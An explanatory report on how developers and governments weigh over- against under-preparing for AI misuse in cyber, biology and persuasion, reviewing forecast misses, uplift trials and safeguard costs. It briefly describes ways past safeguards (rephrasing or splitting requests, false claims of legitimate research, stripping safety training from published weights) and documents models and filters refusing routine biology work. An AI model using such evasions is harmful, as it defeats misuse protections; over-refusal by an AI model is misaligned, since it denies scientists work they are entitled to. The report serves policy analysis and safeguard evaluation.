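# The costs of over- and under-preparing against AI misuse when capability forecasts are wrong

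## The decision and the two ways to get it wrong

AI misuse is a person's use of an AI system to cause harm, such as a thief having a chatbot write the code for a break-in. Safeguards are measures that developers and governments take to make misuse harder or limit the damage it does, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or stockpiling vaccines. Because most safeguards cost money or get in the way of honest people, and some take years to build, developers and governments have to choose them based on forecasts of how quickly AI's dangerous abilities will grow. Past forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated that growth.

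The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may see the harm occur before it has that data.

### Three domains of misuse

The abilities that worry developers and governments most fall into a few areas, or domains. Three matter here: cyber, biology and persuasion.

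In cyber misuse, people use AI to break into computers or to write software that does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a November 2025 case in which an AI developer found that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with humans stepping in only at critical decision points.

In biology, the fear is that someone with no laboratory training could ask a model why their culture of a dangerous virus keeps dying and get an answer good enough to carry on. Researchers have mostly measured the knowledge models can provide. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. An attacker would still need equipment, regulated materials and manual skill, and experts disagree about how much of an obstacle these are.

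The typical misuse in persuasion is a covert influence operation, in which a government or political group runs many fake accounts and has a model write their posts. Developers have caught users trying this but found little sign that people shared the posts. In experiments, though, AI-written arguments shift people's stated opinions at least as much as arguments by non-expert humans. Researchers also disagree about where legitimate influence ends and manipulation begins, a problem of definition that the other domains mostly lack.

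*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) records many incidents and strong evidence for AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud. For biology, it relies instead on a warning from an international group of experts that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs.

### Who decides, and what they control

Developers pick a model's training data, train it to refuse harmful requests, choose their customers, and decide whether to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Publishing the weights can't be undone, because anyone can then copy the model, run it in private and remove its safety training.

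Governments control law and emergency response, and they can order companies to share what they know. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the US government would need to be able to anticipate new AI capabilities, change policy quickly, and contain an incident. It also describes how a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise but lack both the national-security knowledge and the commercial incentive to manage risks to the country.

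Funders, meaning foundations and public research agencies, can pay for protection that no company would sell at a profit, though they cannot make a model refuse anything. Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to OpenAI, described one such programme in June 2026 (*Resilience in the age of AI*). The foundation was then finalising more than $130 million in grants. Its plans for biology include protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures, and in cyber it plans to help organisations that cannot afford strong defences. Persuasion is not among its four initial areas.

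### Four kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards restrict the model itself. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or add filters that block suspicious questions and answers. All of these sometimes fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attacks on safeguards have become harder, but users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing the question or splitting it into harmless-looking steps.

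A developer can also restrict who may use the model, by checking identities or by releasing it to a small vetted group before the public. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) expresses the effect as a multiplier on the harm AI adds, with ordinary public access set to 1. Limiting access to trusted users gives a multiplier below 1, and publishing the weights can give one above 1, because people can then copy the model, retrain it and build it into automated tools. The multipliers are the researchers' illustrative guesses, since nobody has good measurements of how much a given release policy reduces misuse.

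Detection happens after the model is in use. Developers watch for patterns such as repeated requests for malware and close the accounts involved. This lets them leave more of the model open to everyone, but they sometimes act only after the harm has begun.

Most safeguards, such as account bans and filters, stop working once a model's weights are published, because an attacker can run the model on a private machine without them. Removing dangerous material from the training data remains more effective because the model never contains that knowledge, but developers find it hard to filter enormous datasets accurately.

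The remaining kind of safeguard makes society harder to hurt without restricting AI. Software companies patch flaws, hospitals keep offline backups, firms that make synthetic DNA screen their orders, and schools teach pupils to be wary of fake video. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues for relying more on such measures over time, because restrictions on AI weaken as smaller and smaller groups become able to train advanced models, and because such restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. The paper divides the measures by when they take effect. Avoidance stops a person from acting on a dangerous capability, as DNA screening would. Defence limits the first harm, as a quarantine would, and remedies reduce the damage that follows. Many of these measures have a long record against ordinary hackers and natural outbreaks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found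 little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI-enabled threats.

### Uplift and capability thresholds

How dangerous a model is depends partly on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. If a model gives a recipe that any search engine would find, the uplift is close to zero, even if the recipe is alarming.

The direct way to measure how much a model helps with a task is a controlled trial. Researchers give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. In biology, they cannot assign the real task for legal and moral reasons, so they use harmless stand-ins such as growing low-risk bacteria. These trials therefore don't directly measure how much the model would help with the real task.

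A model's measured uplift also depends on what it is compared with. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures uplift in misuse against a world without generative AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer that counts only "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, and criticises it for never defining "material". Suppose a free model already gives good advice on hacking, and a new one gives slightly better advice. The new model's uplift is large compared with a world without generative AI but tiny compared with the free model. Google considers rival models at a later step, when it judges whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable and looks at whether other public models can do the same with weaker protection.

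Developers use such measurements to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. For example, Anthropic has committed to filters, access controls and tighter security at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

Thresholds vary a good deal between companies:

- **What they measure.** Anterola and colleagues compared the wording of the cyber thresholds. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google's depends on how much expected harm the model adds (attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage of a success). One model can therefore cross OpenAI's lower line and not Google's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold at all.
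- **How much harm counts.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law on frontier AI starts at 50 people or one billion dollars.
- **Whether persuasion is included.** Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework, through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

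The thresholds also change. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, in the third update to its policy in two months.

A company that plans to act only when a model crosses a threshold still needs forecasts, because tests seldom settle whether the model has crossed it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, about an unreleased model called Astra. Early results had led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, its higher threshold. While testing continued, it tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Anthropic had used similar reasoning in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse without definite evidence that the model needed them. A company that acts whenever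 it cannot rule out danger accepts some risk of doing too much in order to reduce the risk of doing too little.

### The two errors

The danger can grow quickly or slowly, and the safeguards can be strong or weak, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Danger grows fast | Danger grows slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong safeguards** | Safeguards match the danger | **Over-preparation:** money spent and honest users blocked for little protection |
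| **Weak safeguards** | **Under-preparation:** attacks succeed that safeguards could have stopped or softened | Safeguards match the danger, and people use AI freely |

Over-preparation means adopting safeguards that turn out to be stronger, earlier or more restrictive than the danger required, while under-preparation means adopting them too late or making them too weak. CNAS warns the US government against policies based only on speculative fears, but also against a wait-and-see approach, which it considers inadequate for many AI risks because effective protection takes time to develop.

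The table oversimplifies by treating each domain as one danger and one set of safeguards, when the same safeguard can affect people very differently. Suppose a developer makes its model refuse all questions about breaking into computers. Security staff who need to test their own networks lose a useful tool, while a capable attacker switches to a model with published weights and loses very little. The developer has made both errors with one rule, which is too strict for the defenders and too weak against the attacker.

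The problem also arises in biology, where researchers have got past some models' filters by claiming to need the information for legitimate research, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A stricter filter stops more people who lie about this but also refuses more real virologists, so it mostly moves the error from one group to the other. Identity checks can work better because they let the developer treat the two groups differently, but they only cover the developer's own service. One survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools found that just 3% had any safeguards. A chatbot company can therefore be over-prepared for biological misuse even though the domain as a whole is under-prepared.

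### Why the costs are unequal

If the two errors cost the same, the sensible policy would be to aim at the middle of the forecast. They rarely do.

The two errors differ first in how much harm they can do. An unneeded safeguard wastes the money spent on it and loses the benefits of whatever it blocked. A missing one can lead to as much harm as the worst attack it would have stopped, which in biology could mean a pandemic. But over-preparation could also lead to deaths, for example if a rule slowed medical research for years. The balance also depends on the domain. Google notes that defences against some chemical and biological threats are hard to build, that automated defence and social adaptation can offset some of the danger in cyber, and that manipulation does its harm more slowly. Even so, it recommends the same minimum level of security against model theft in all three domains.

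The two errors also harm different people. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in repeated rounds. The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and gave most responsibility for addressing those risks to developers and to governments and other rule-setters. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. An attack mostly harms people outside the company, and it is often unclear whether the law would make the company compensate them. So a developer left to its own incentives will tend to prepare too little. A minister may be inclined to prepare too much, because voters notice an attack more readily than they notice that restrictions kept a medicine from being developed.

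Finally, the effects of over-preparing appear sooner than those of under-preparing. A blocked user complains at once, and the price of a stockpile appears in this year's budget. Weak safeguards can look adequate for years, until someone tests them, and a harm spread thinly over many people may never be traced to its source. Under-preparing can also lead to over-preparing later. CNAS points to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which set nuclear power back by decades, and fears that an AI disaster would provoke a similar backlash.

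Decision-makers have to choose how much to prepare for AI misuse before anyone knows whether the forecast is right. They start by measuring how far off past forecasts were and estimating how bad each kind of mistake would be, then use both to set a level of preparation for cyber, biology and persuasion. Next they decide what to build now and what to hold in reserve, and divide a limited budget among the three domains. Once events have shown how fast the danger grew, they can judge the choice by what could have been known at the time.

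## Measuring how far forecasts have missed in each domain

Before relying on a forecast of AI's dangerous abilities, a developer or government can check how earlier forecasts turned out. They need an error record that lists each past forecast, when it was made, the outcome, and the direction and size of the miss. The direction matters because underestimating the danger leads to under-preparation, while overestimating it leads to over-preparation.

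How to measure a miss depends on what people predicted. For a test score, the miss is the result minus the forecast, and for a date, it is the number of years between the two. Probabilities are harder because one outcome rarely proves a probability wrong. Events with a 30% chance should still happen three times in ten. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 30% to an event that happened scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score is informative only when averaged over many questions.

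The date of the forecast also matters. Forecasting sites often display the last forecast before a question closed, when the answer may already have been obvious. A government that had to order vaccines two years earlier could not have used that forecast.

### Three targets

Forecasts about AI misuse have three different targets, and people can be right about one while being badly wrong about another.

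Benchmark scores, which are results on a fixed set of test questions, are easy to check, so most of the good evidence on forecast errors concerns them. But a model can do well on a virology exam and still be little help to someone working in a laboratory. Uplift, or how much a model improves what people can do, is closer to what matters, but measuring it takes a controlled trial. Forecasts of actual harm are the hardest to score, because the worst events are rare and because harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how well others defend against it.

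Some forecasts predict the danger rating a company will give its own model. This rating is a judgement based partly on benchmarks and partly on trials, and a company may raise it as a precaution, so it is weaker evidence of capability than a measured result.

### Cyber

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question was about the best score any AI would reach by the end of 2025 on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from professional competitions. The fastest human teams had solved the puzzles in times ranging from two minutes to 25 hours. The median prediction for the best AI score was 62%, and the result was 82%.

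Their other benchmark forecasts were mostly closer. Epoch AI, a research group that helped to analyse the results, gives these figures:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering | 1.1 | 1.13 |
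| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |

Half of the respondents expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and most had come through the organisers' newsletter and social media posts. They still underestimated progress in hacking. Based on explanations from a few dozen respondents, Epoch AI suggests that some focused on how hard the puzzles were instead of extending the existing trend, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny.

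Part of the miss also came from the survey itself. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. Adding the same rise to the correct figure would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the miss. Nobody knows whether respondents would have reasoned that way, but an error record should include the information forecasters had as well as their forecasts.

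The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a longer series of cyber measurements. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its hacking tasks, then works out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate would multiply the task length by 2.8 and the faster one by 5.9.

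AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI describes its curve as a fit to past results, not a prediction, so counting this as a failed forecast would be unfair. Still, a planner who had extended the curve would have underestimated the models' capabilities. The size of that error is unclear because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and the longest takes an expert only 12 hours.

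AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower. A newer version of the same model soon completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, so the improvement between two versions of one model was enough to put a forecast out of date.

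The institute then spent five months on Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168 and quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

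De Zoete's remark clearly shows the direction of the miss, but nobody can calculate its size because the institute had not published a date by which it expected a model to succeed. The result is also a limited measure of danger because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra starting access, and no human defenders were trying to stop them.

At least one cyber prediction may have been too fast. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, the leading company's model becomes a good hacker in late 2025 as a side effect of learning to code. FutureSearch (2026) compares this with the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, which would make the scenario a few months early. But an attacker had already used AI to automate most of an intrusion by November 2025, and "a good hacker" is vague enough that a generous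 judge could call the scenario correct.

The record of forecasts about actual harm is much thinner than the record on what models can do. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered critical infrastructure in the G20 countries, such as power grids and hospitals. The question ran from December 2025 to 1 July 2026. The 67 forecasters' final forecast was 4%, and no such attack happened. That was the last value before the question closed, though, so it doesn't show how well they judged the risk in December. The conditions also excluded attacks by criminals without links to a state and spying that disrupted nothing, so a great deal of AI-assisted crime could have happened without changing the result.

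Longer-range forecasts will take years to score, and some can never be fully scored. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts expected cybercrime losses by 2031 to be about 52% higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. Only one of those scenarios can happen, so nobody will observe the difference between them.

### Biology

The largest underestimate in the record concerns virology. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records. It asked them to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change under 13 scenarios of AI capabilities and under various safeguards.

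In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Several other abilities raised it by a similar amount. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the risk was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

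Most participants expected the abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the median respondent's date for the virology test as after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then gave the test to teams of virologists and to current models, and found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team by April 2025. The ability had arrived within months of the survey, more than five years before the median respondent expected it.

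The median expert's answers imply that the true risk is now 1.5% a year, but nobody can check this by waiting for 2028. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the risk is 0.3% a year and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a quiet decade would hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates.

Experts also may not stand by the higher number. Some months after o3 passed the test, the institute surveyed a different panel about a similar event in 2028, and the median answer was 0.3% again. The second panel may have thought the test less important than the first did, or people may be bad at predicting how much news will change their minds.

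Respondents to the AI Digest survey that included Cybench also underestimated biological risk. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger from Medium to High during 2025. Epoch AI counts this as having happened, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.49. Respondents gave a higher chance, 60%, to a rise in the cyber rating from Low to Medium. That also happened, so this forecast has a Brier score of 0.16.

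The biology result is less certain than it looks because the question relied on a rating system that OpenAI replaced in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the question as ambiguous. The later analysis scored it as a yes because GPT-5.2 appeared to meet the old system's description of High, which included giving people with basic training meaningful help to create a biological threat. The forecasters had doubted that models could help non-experts this much.

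### The laboratory trial

The best direct test of that doubt is evidence against it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working towards making a harmless virus. The researchers gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Nobody taught the participants any techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

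The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) finished all three, compared with five of those without it (6.6%).

Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 people before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology.

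| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 16% | 8% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The overall forecast clearly overestimated what novices with AI could achieve. If it had been right, about 21 people with AI would have finished, instead of four.

It's much less clear that forecasters overestimated uplift. They expected people with AI to succeed 2.25 times as often as people without it. The observed ratio was 0.79, but there were only nine successes in total, so the 95% confidence interval (0.24 to 2.62) is wide enough to include the forecast. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. The forecasts implied that AI would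 multiply the odds by about 2.7, an effect the trial could easily have missed.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

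The models' errors may have limited the benefit. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Using AI more did not predict success on the cell-culture task, the only one with enough successes to check.

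*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on a set of biology tests done entirely on a computer. The researchers think they may have understated the effect on one long virology problem, because they gave the novices the key scientific paper at the start. A forecaster who expected a similar gain in the laboratory would have greatly overestimated how much the models of 2025 helped novices there.

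Active Site's result may not hold for later models, and its participants were beginners. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, 33 PhD-level biologists worked on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, though even the best plan was not fully workable. The test was a paper exercise, so it provides little evidence about whether the gain would carry over to laboratory work.

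Repeating the Active Site trial with newer models would be more informative. After seeing the 2025 result, forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They also lowered their median estimate of the epidemic risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. Some of them may be giving too much weight to one small trial.

The superforecasters did best here and the virologists worst. In a 2022 tournament on long-term risks, however, superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge the most, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Neither group has been reliably better across both kinds of question, so these results don't show that generalists would be the better choice in future.

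### Persuasion

Before the 2024 elections, many politicians and technology executives warned that AI-made disinformation could change the results. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared it to an atomic bomb. The Munich Security Conference reviewed the year to September and concluded that AI had been less common in disinformation campaigns, and had less impact, than widely expected. That assessment came before the US presidential election in November.

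The warnings about AI in elections were probably too strong, but we can't score their accuracy because the people who compared the technology to an atomic bomb didn't say how many votes it would change. Warnings about the 2026 elections have the same problem unless they include a specific outcome that someone can check later.

Even a precise forecast of how AI fakes will affect votes would be hard to check. A few days before Slovakia's election in late 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of Progressive Slovakia appeared to discuss rigging the vote. His party unexpectedly lost. Many things affect an election, and nobody can know how this one would have gone without the recording.

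One question with a deadline avoided this problem because it was about what a politician would say. Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023), open from May 2023 to the end of 2024, covered whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a major election defeat on a deepfake (a fake image, video or recording). None did. The site shows a crowd prediction of 1%, but this is a late value and doesn't show how accurate the crowd was earlier. The site also scores the crowd over the life of a question. Someone who answers 50% throughout scores zero, and anyone who does worse gets a negative score. The crowd scored −51.7, so it must have rated the event more likely than not for at least part of those 19 months. This is an overestimate, although it concerns what politicians claim rather than how voters behave.

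Respondents to the AI Digest survey also gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating to High, but OpenAI removed the category, so there is no outcome to compare with the forecast.

Researchers can measure persuasion more directly in experiments than in elections, by comparing the opinions of people who have and have not read an AI's arguments. AI-written arguments shift opinions in such experiments, but this doesn't show whether the election warnings were right. Participants read what the researcher gives them, while a propagandist must first get people's attention and then compete with the other side. AI-written arguments could therefore have a large effect in an experiment but a small effect on an election.

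A persuasion forecast can be scored only if it specifies the experiment in advance. For example, a forecaster could predict that in a trial with at least 5,000 voters, a ten-minute conversation with a leading model will move support for a named policy by more than five percentage points, measured a month later. The delay matters because a change of opinion that fades right after the survey is of little use to anyone trying to win an election.

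### The record by domain

| Domain and target | Direction | Size | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber:** benchmark | Underestimate | 20 points on Cybench, perhaps half of it due to an outdated starting figure | Good, but only one benchmark |
| **Cyber:** simulated networks | Underestimate | Unknown, as there was no published date to compare | Clear result, vague forecast |
| **Cyber:** harm | Unclear | Final forecast of 4% for an event that did not happen | Weak, because the forecast is a late one |
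| **Biology:** benchmark | Underestimate | More than five years on the virology test | Good, but only one test |
| **Biology:** company rating | Underestimate | 30% for an event scored as having happened | Weak, because the rating system changed |
| **Biology:** laboratory work | Overestimate | 27% expected to finish with AI, 5.2% did | Good for the success rate, weak for uplift |
| **Biology:** harm | Unknown | Cannot be scored yet | None |
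| **Persuasion:** company rating | Unknown | Cannot be scored | None |
| **Persuasion:** harm | Probably an overestimate | Unknown | Weak, as most predictions had no numbers |

Forecasters may tend to underestimate what AI can do on tests and overestimate what people will do with it, but the record is too short to establish this. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, three independent misses would all fall on the same side a quarter of the time. These misses also aren't independent. The Cybench and virology results both came soon after companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering, so anyone who failed to foresee how good those models would be got both forecasts wrong for the same reason. And the same survey respondents who underestimated AI's hacking performance overestimated its score on SWE-bench Verified by 7 points.

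Forecasters also adjust after they miss. Those who expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed now expect 7% with newer models, and their next miss could easily be in the other direction. It is therefore safer for a planner to keep the central estimate and allow for errors at least as large as past ones in both directions than to add 20 points to every new cyber forecast or divide every biology forecast by five.

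## Pricing safeguards that are unneeded or too restrictive

Some past forecasts overestimated the danger, so developers and governments should expect some of their safeguards to turn out stricter than necessary. To decide how much unnecessary strictness to accept, they need to know what burdens it creates and who bears them.

If a developer builds a strict filter when a lighter one would have been enough, only the strict filter's extra burden counts as over-preparation. Similarly, a user whose question is blocked loses only what the answer was worth beyond the next-best source. A pupil who looks it up in a textbook loses a few minutes, while a researcher whose overnight analysis stopped halfway may lose a day.

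| Cost | Who pays | What can be measured |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing | The developer, and customers through prices | Computing overhead and staff numbers |
| Legitimate work blocked | Users, and people who would have benefited from their work | The rate of false refusals, but rarely the value of the lost work |
| Delayed release | Customers and the developer | The length of the delay and some lost sales |
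| Defenders denied tools | Security teams and the people they protect | Days without access, but hardly ever the flaws left unfixed |
| Lost trust | The developer, and anyone who later ignores a justified warning | Cancellations and surveys |

A developer can find what it spends on staff and computing in its own accounts. Most of the other burdens of strict safeguards fall on people outside the company, so a developer that counts only its own spending will underestimate the total.

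### Computing and staff

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous material, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first generation, now mainly of historical interest, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

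Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company reduced both figures. Anthropic first built a filter that reads each question together with its answer, which cut successful attacks by more than half but increased computing by 50%. It then added a first check that needs very little computing because it reuses calculations the main model has already made, and sent only suspicious exchanges on to the larger filter. The final system adds about 1% to computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the research paper on the new system, reports an overhead 3.5% as large as the old system's, which is also just under 1% of computing. In a month of real use, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate for any version Anthropic had evaluated.

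A false-refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, so the rate in some fields can be much higher. If 5% of queries concern biology and all the false refusals fall on them, the rate for biology is 1%, and it would be higher still for virologists.

Staff costs are harder to estimate. In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. It hasn't published the cost, which would have to include the value of the work those people would otherwise have done.

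### How often filters block legitimate work

Researchers measure false refusals by giving models legitimate requests and counting how many the models refuse. A model that never refuses would get a perfect score, so the better tests also include requests that a model should refuse.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks that hide a hazard. One routine task is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. One hazardous task is a request for help producing an unnamed protein, and only someone who examines the attached sequence file will discover that the protein is toxic.

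One study tested 16 configurations, each a model combined with software that lets it open files and work through a task in steps. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than disguised hazardous ones.

A filter that reacts to something only loosely connected with danger can block harmless work and also miss real threats. One that reacts to words such as "pathogen" will stop an antivenom researcher but let through a toxin described only as a protein in a file. Most refusals came from the companies' separate filters, which acted before the model had examined the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

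Making such a filter stricter doesn't solve the problem, because configurations that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more routine ones (a correlation of 0.91). To block more hazardous tasks without blocking more routine ones, a developer needs a filter that examines the biology. There is weak evidence that this would help. When Wintermute and colleagues asked the models to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6% of hazardous tasks, up from 13%. Few judgements were left to count, because the companies' filters had already blocked so many tasks.

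The test probably makes filters look worse than they are in ordinary use. Its designers chose routine tasks that contain alarming words and wrote hazardous tasks that avoid them, whereas many people who intend harm will ask directly for what they want. The designers also say that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, and that a cautious developer could reasonably refuse some of them.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) used plainer questions and got a more favourable result. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts in three groups. A model should refuse to answer the most dangerous prompts, such as how to get past the checks on orders for synthetic DNA, for the general public and nearly everyone else. It should explain the research methods in the middle group only to verified scientists. It should always answer the remaining 144 prompts, which are harmless, though many touch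 on sensitive subjects.

The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. Refusal rates for the 398 prompts in the two riskier groups ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, the lowest share. Its mistakes were concentrated in subjects close to the dangerous ones.

Even the four models that refused most often answered up to 83% of the prompts on one of the most dangerous themes, which the researchers keep secret.

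A developer can make a model safer without blocking harmless prompts more often. Between May and July 2026, the share of risky prompts that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter. The share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless prompts but failed to complete 44% of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. One reason for the gap is that BioTIER uses single questions, while BioSecBench-Refusal uses long tasks that a refusal at any step can end. The tests also define mistakes differently. Under BioTIER's standard, a model should refuse to give detailed virus-engineering methods to anyone it has not verified, so refusing an unverified virologist would count as correct, even though the virologist loses as much work as if the refusal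 were counted as a mistake.

A high refusal rate is weak evidence that a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models sets of three protein-design requests that differed only in how dangerous the target was. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. It scored each model by Youden's J, which is roughly the share of risky requests the model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, though six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than its predecessors', and it was no better at refusing risky requests.

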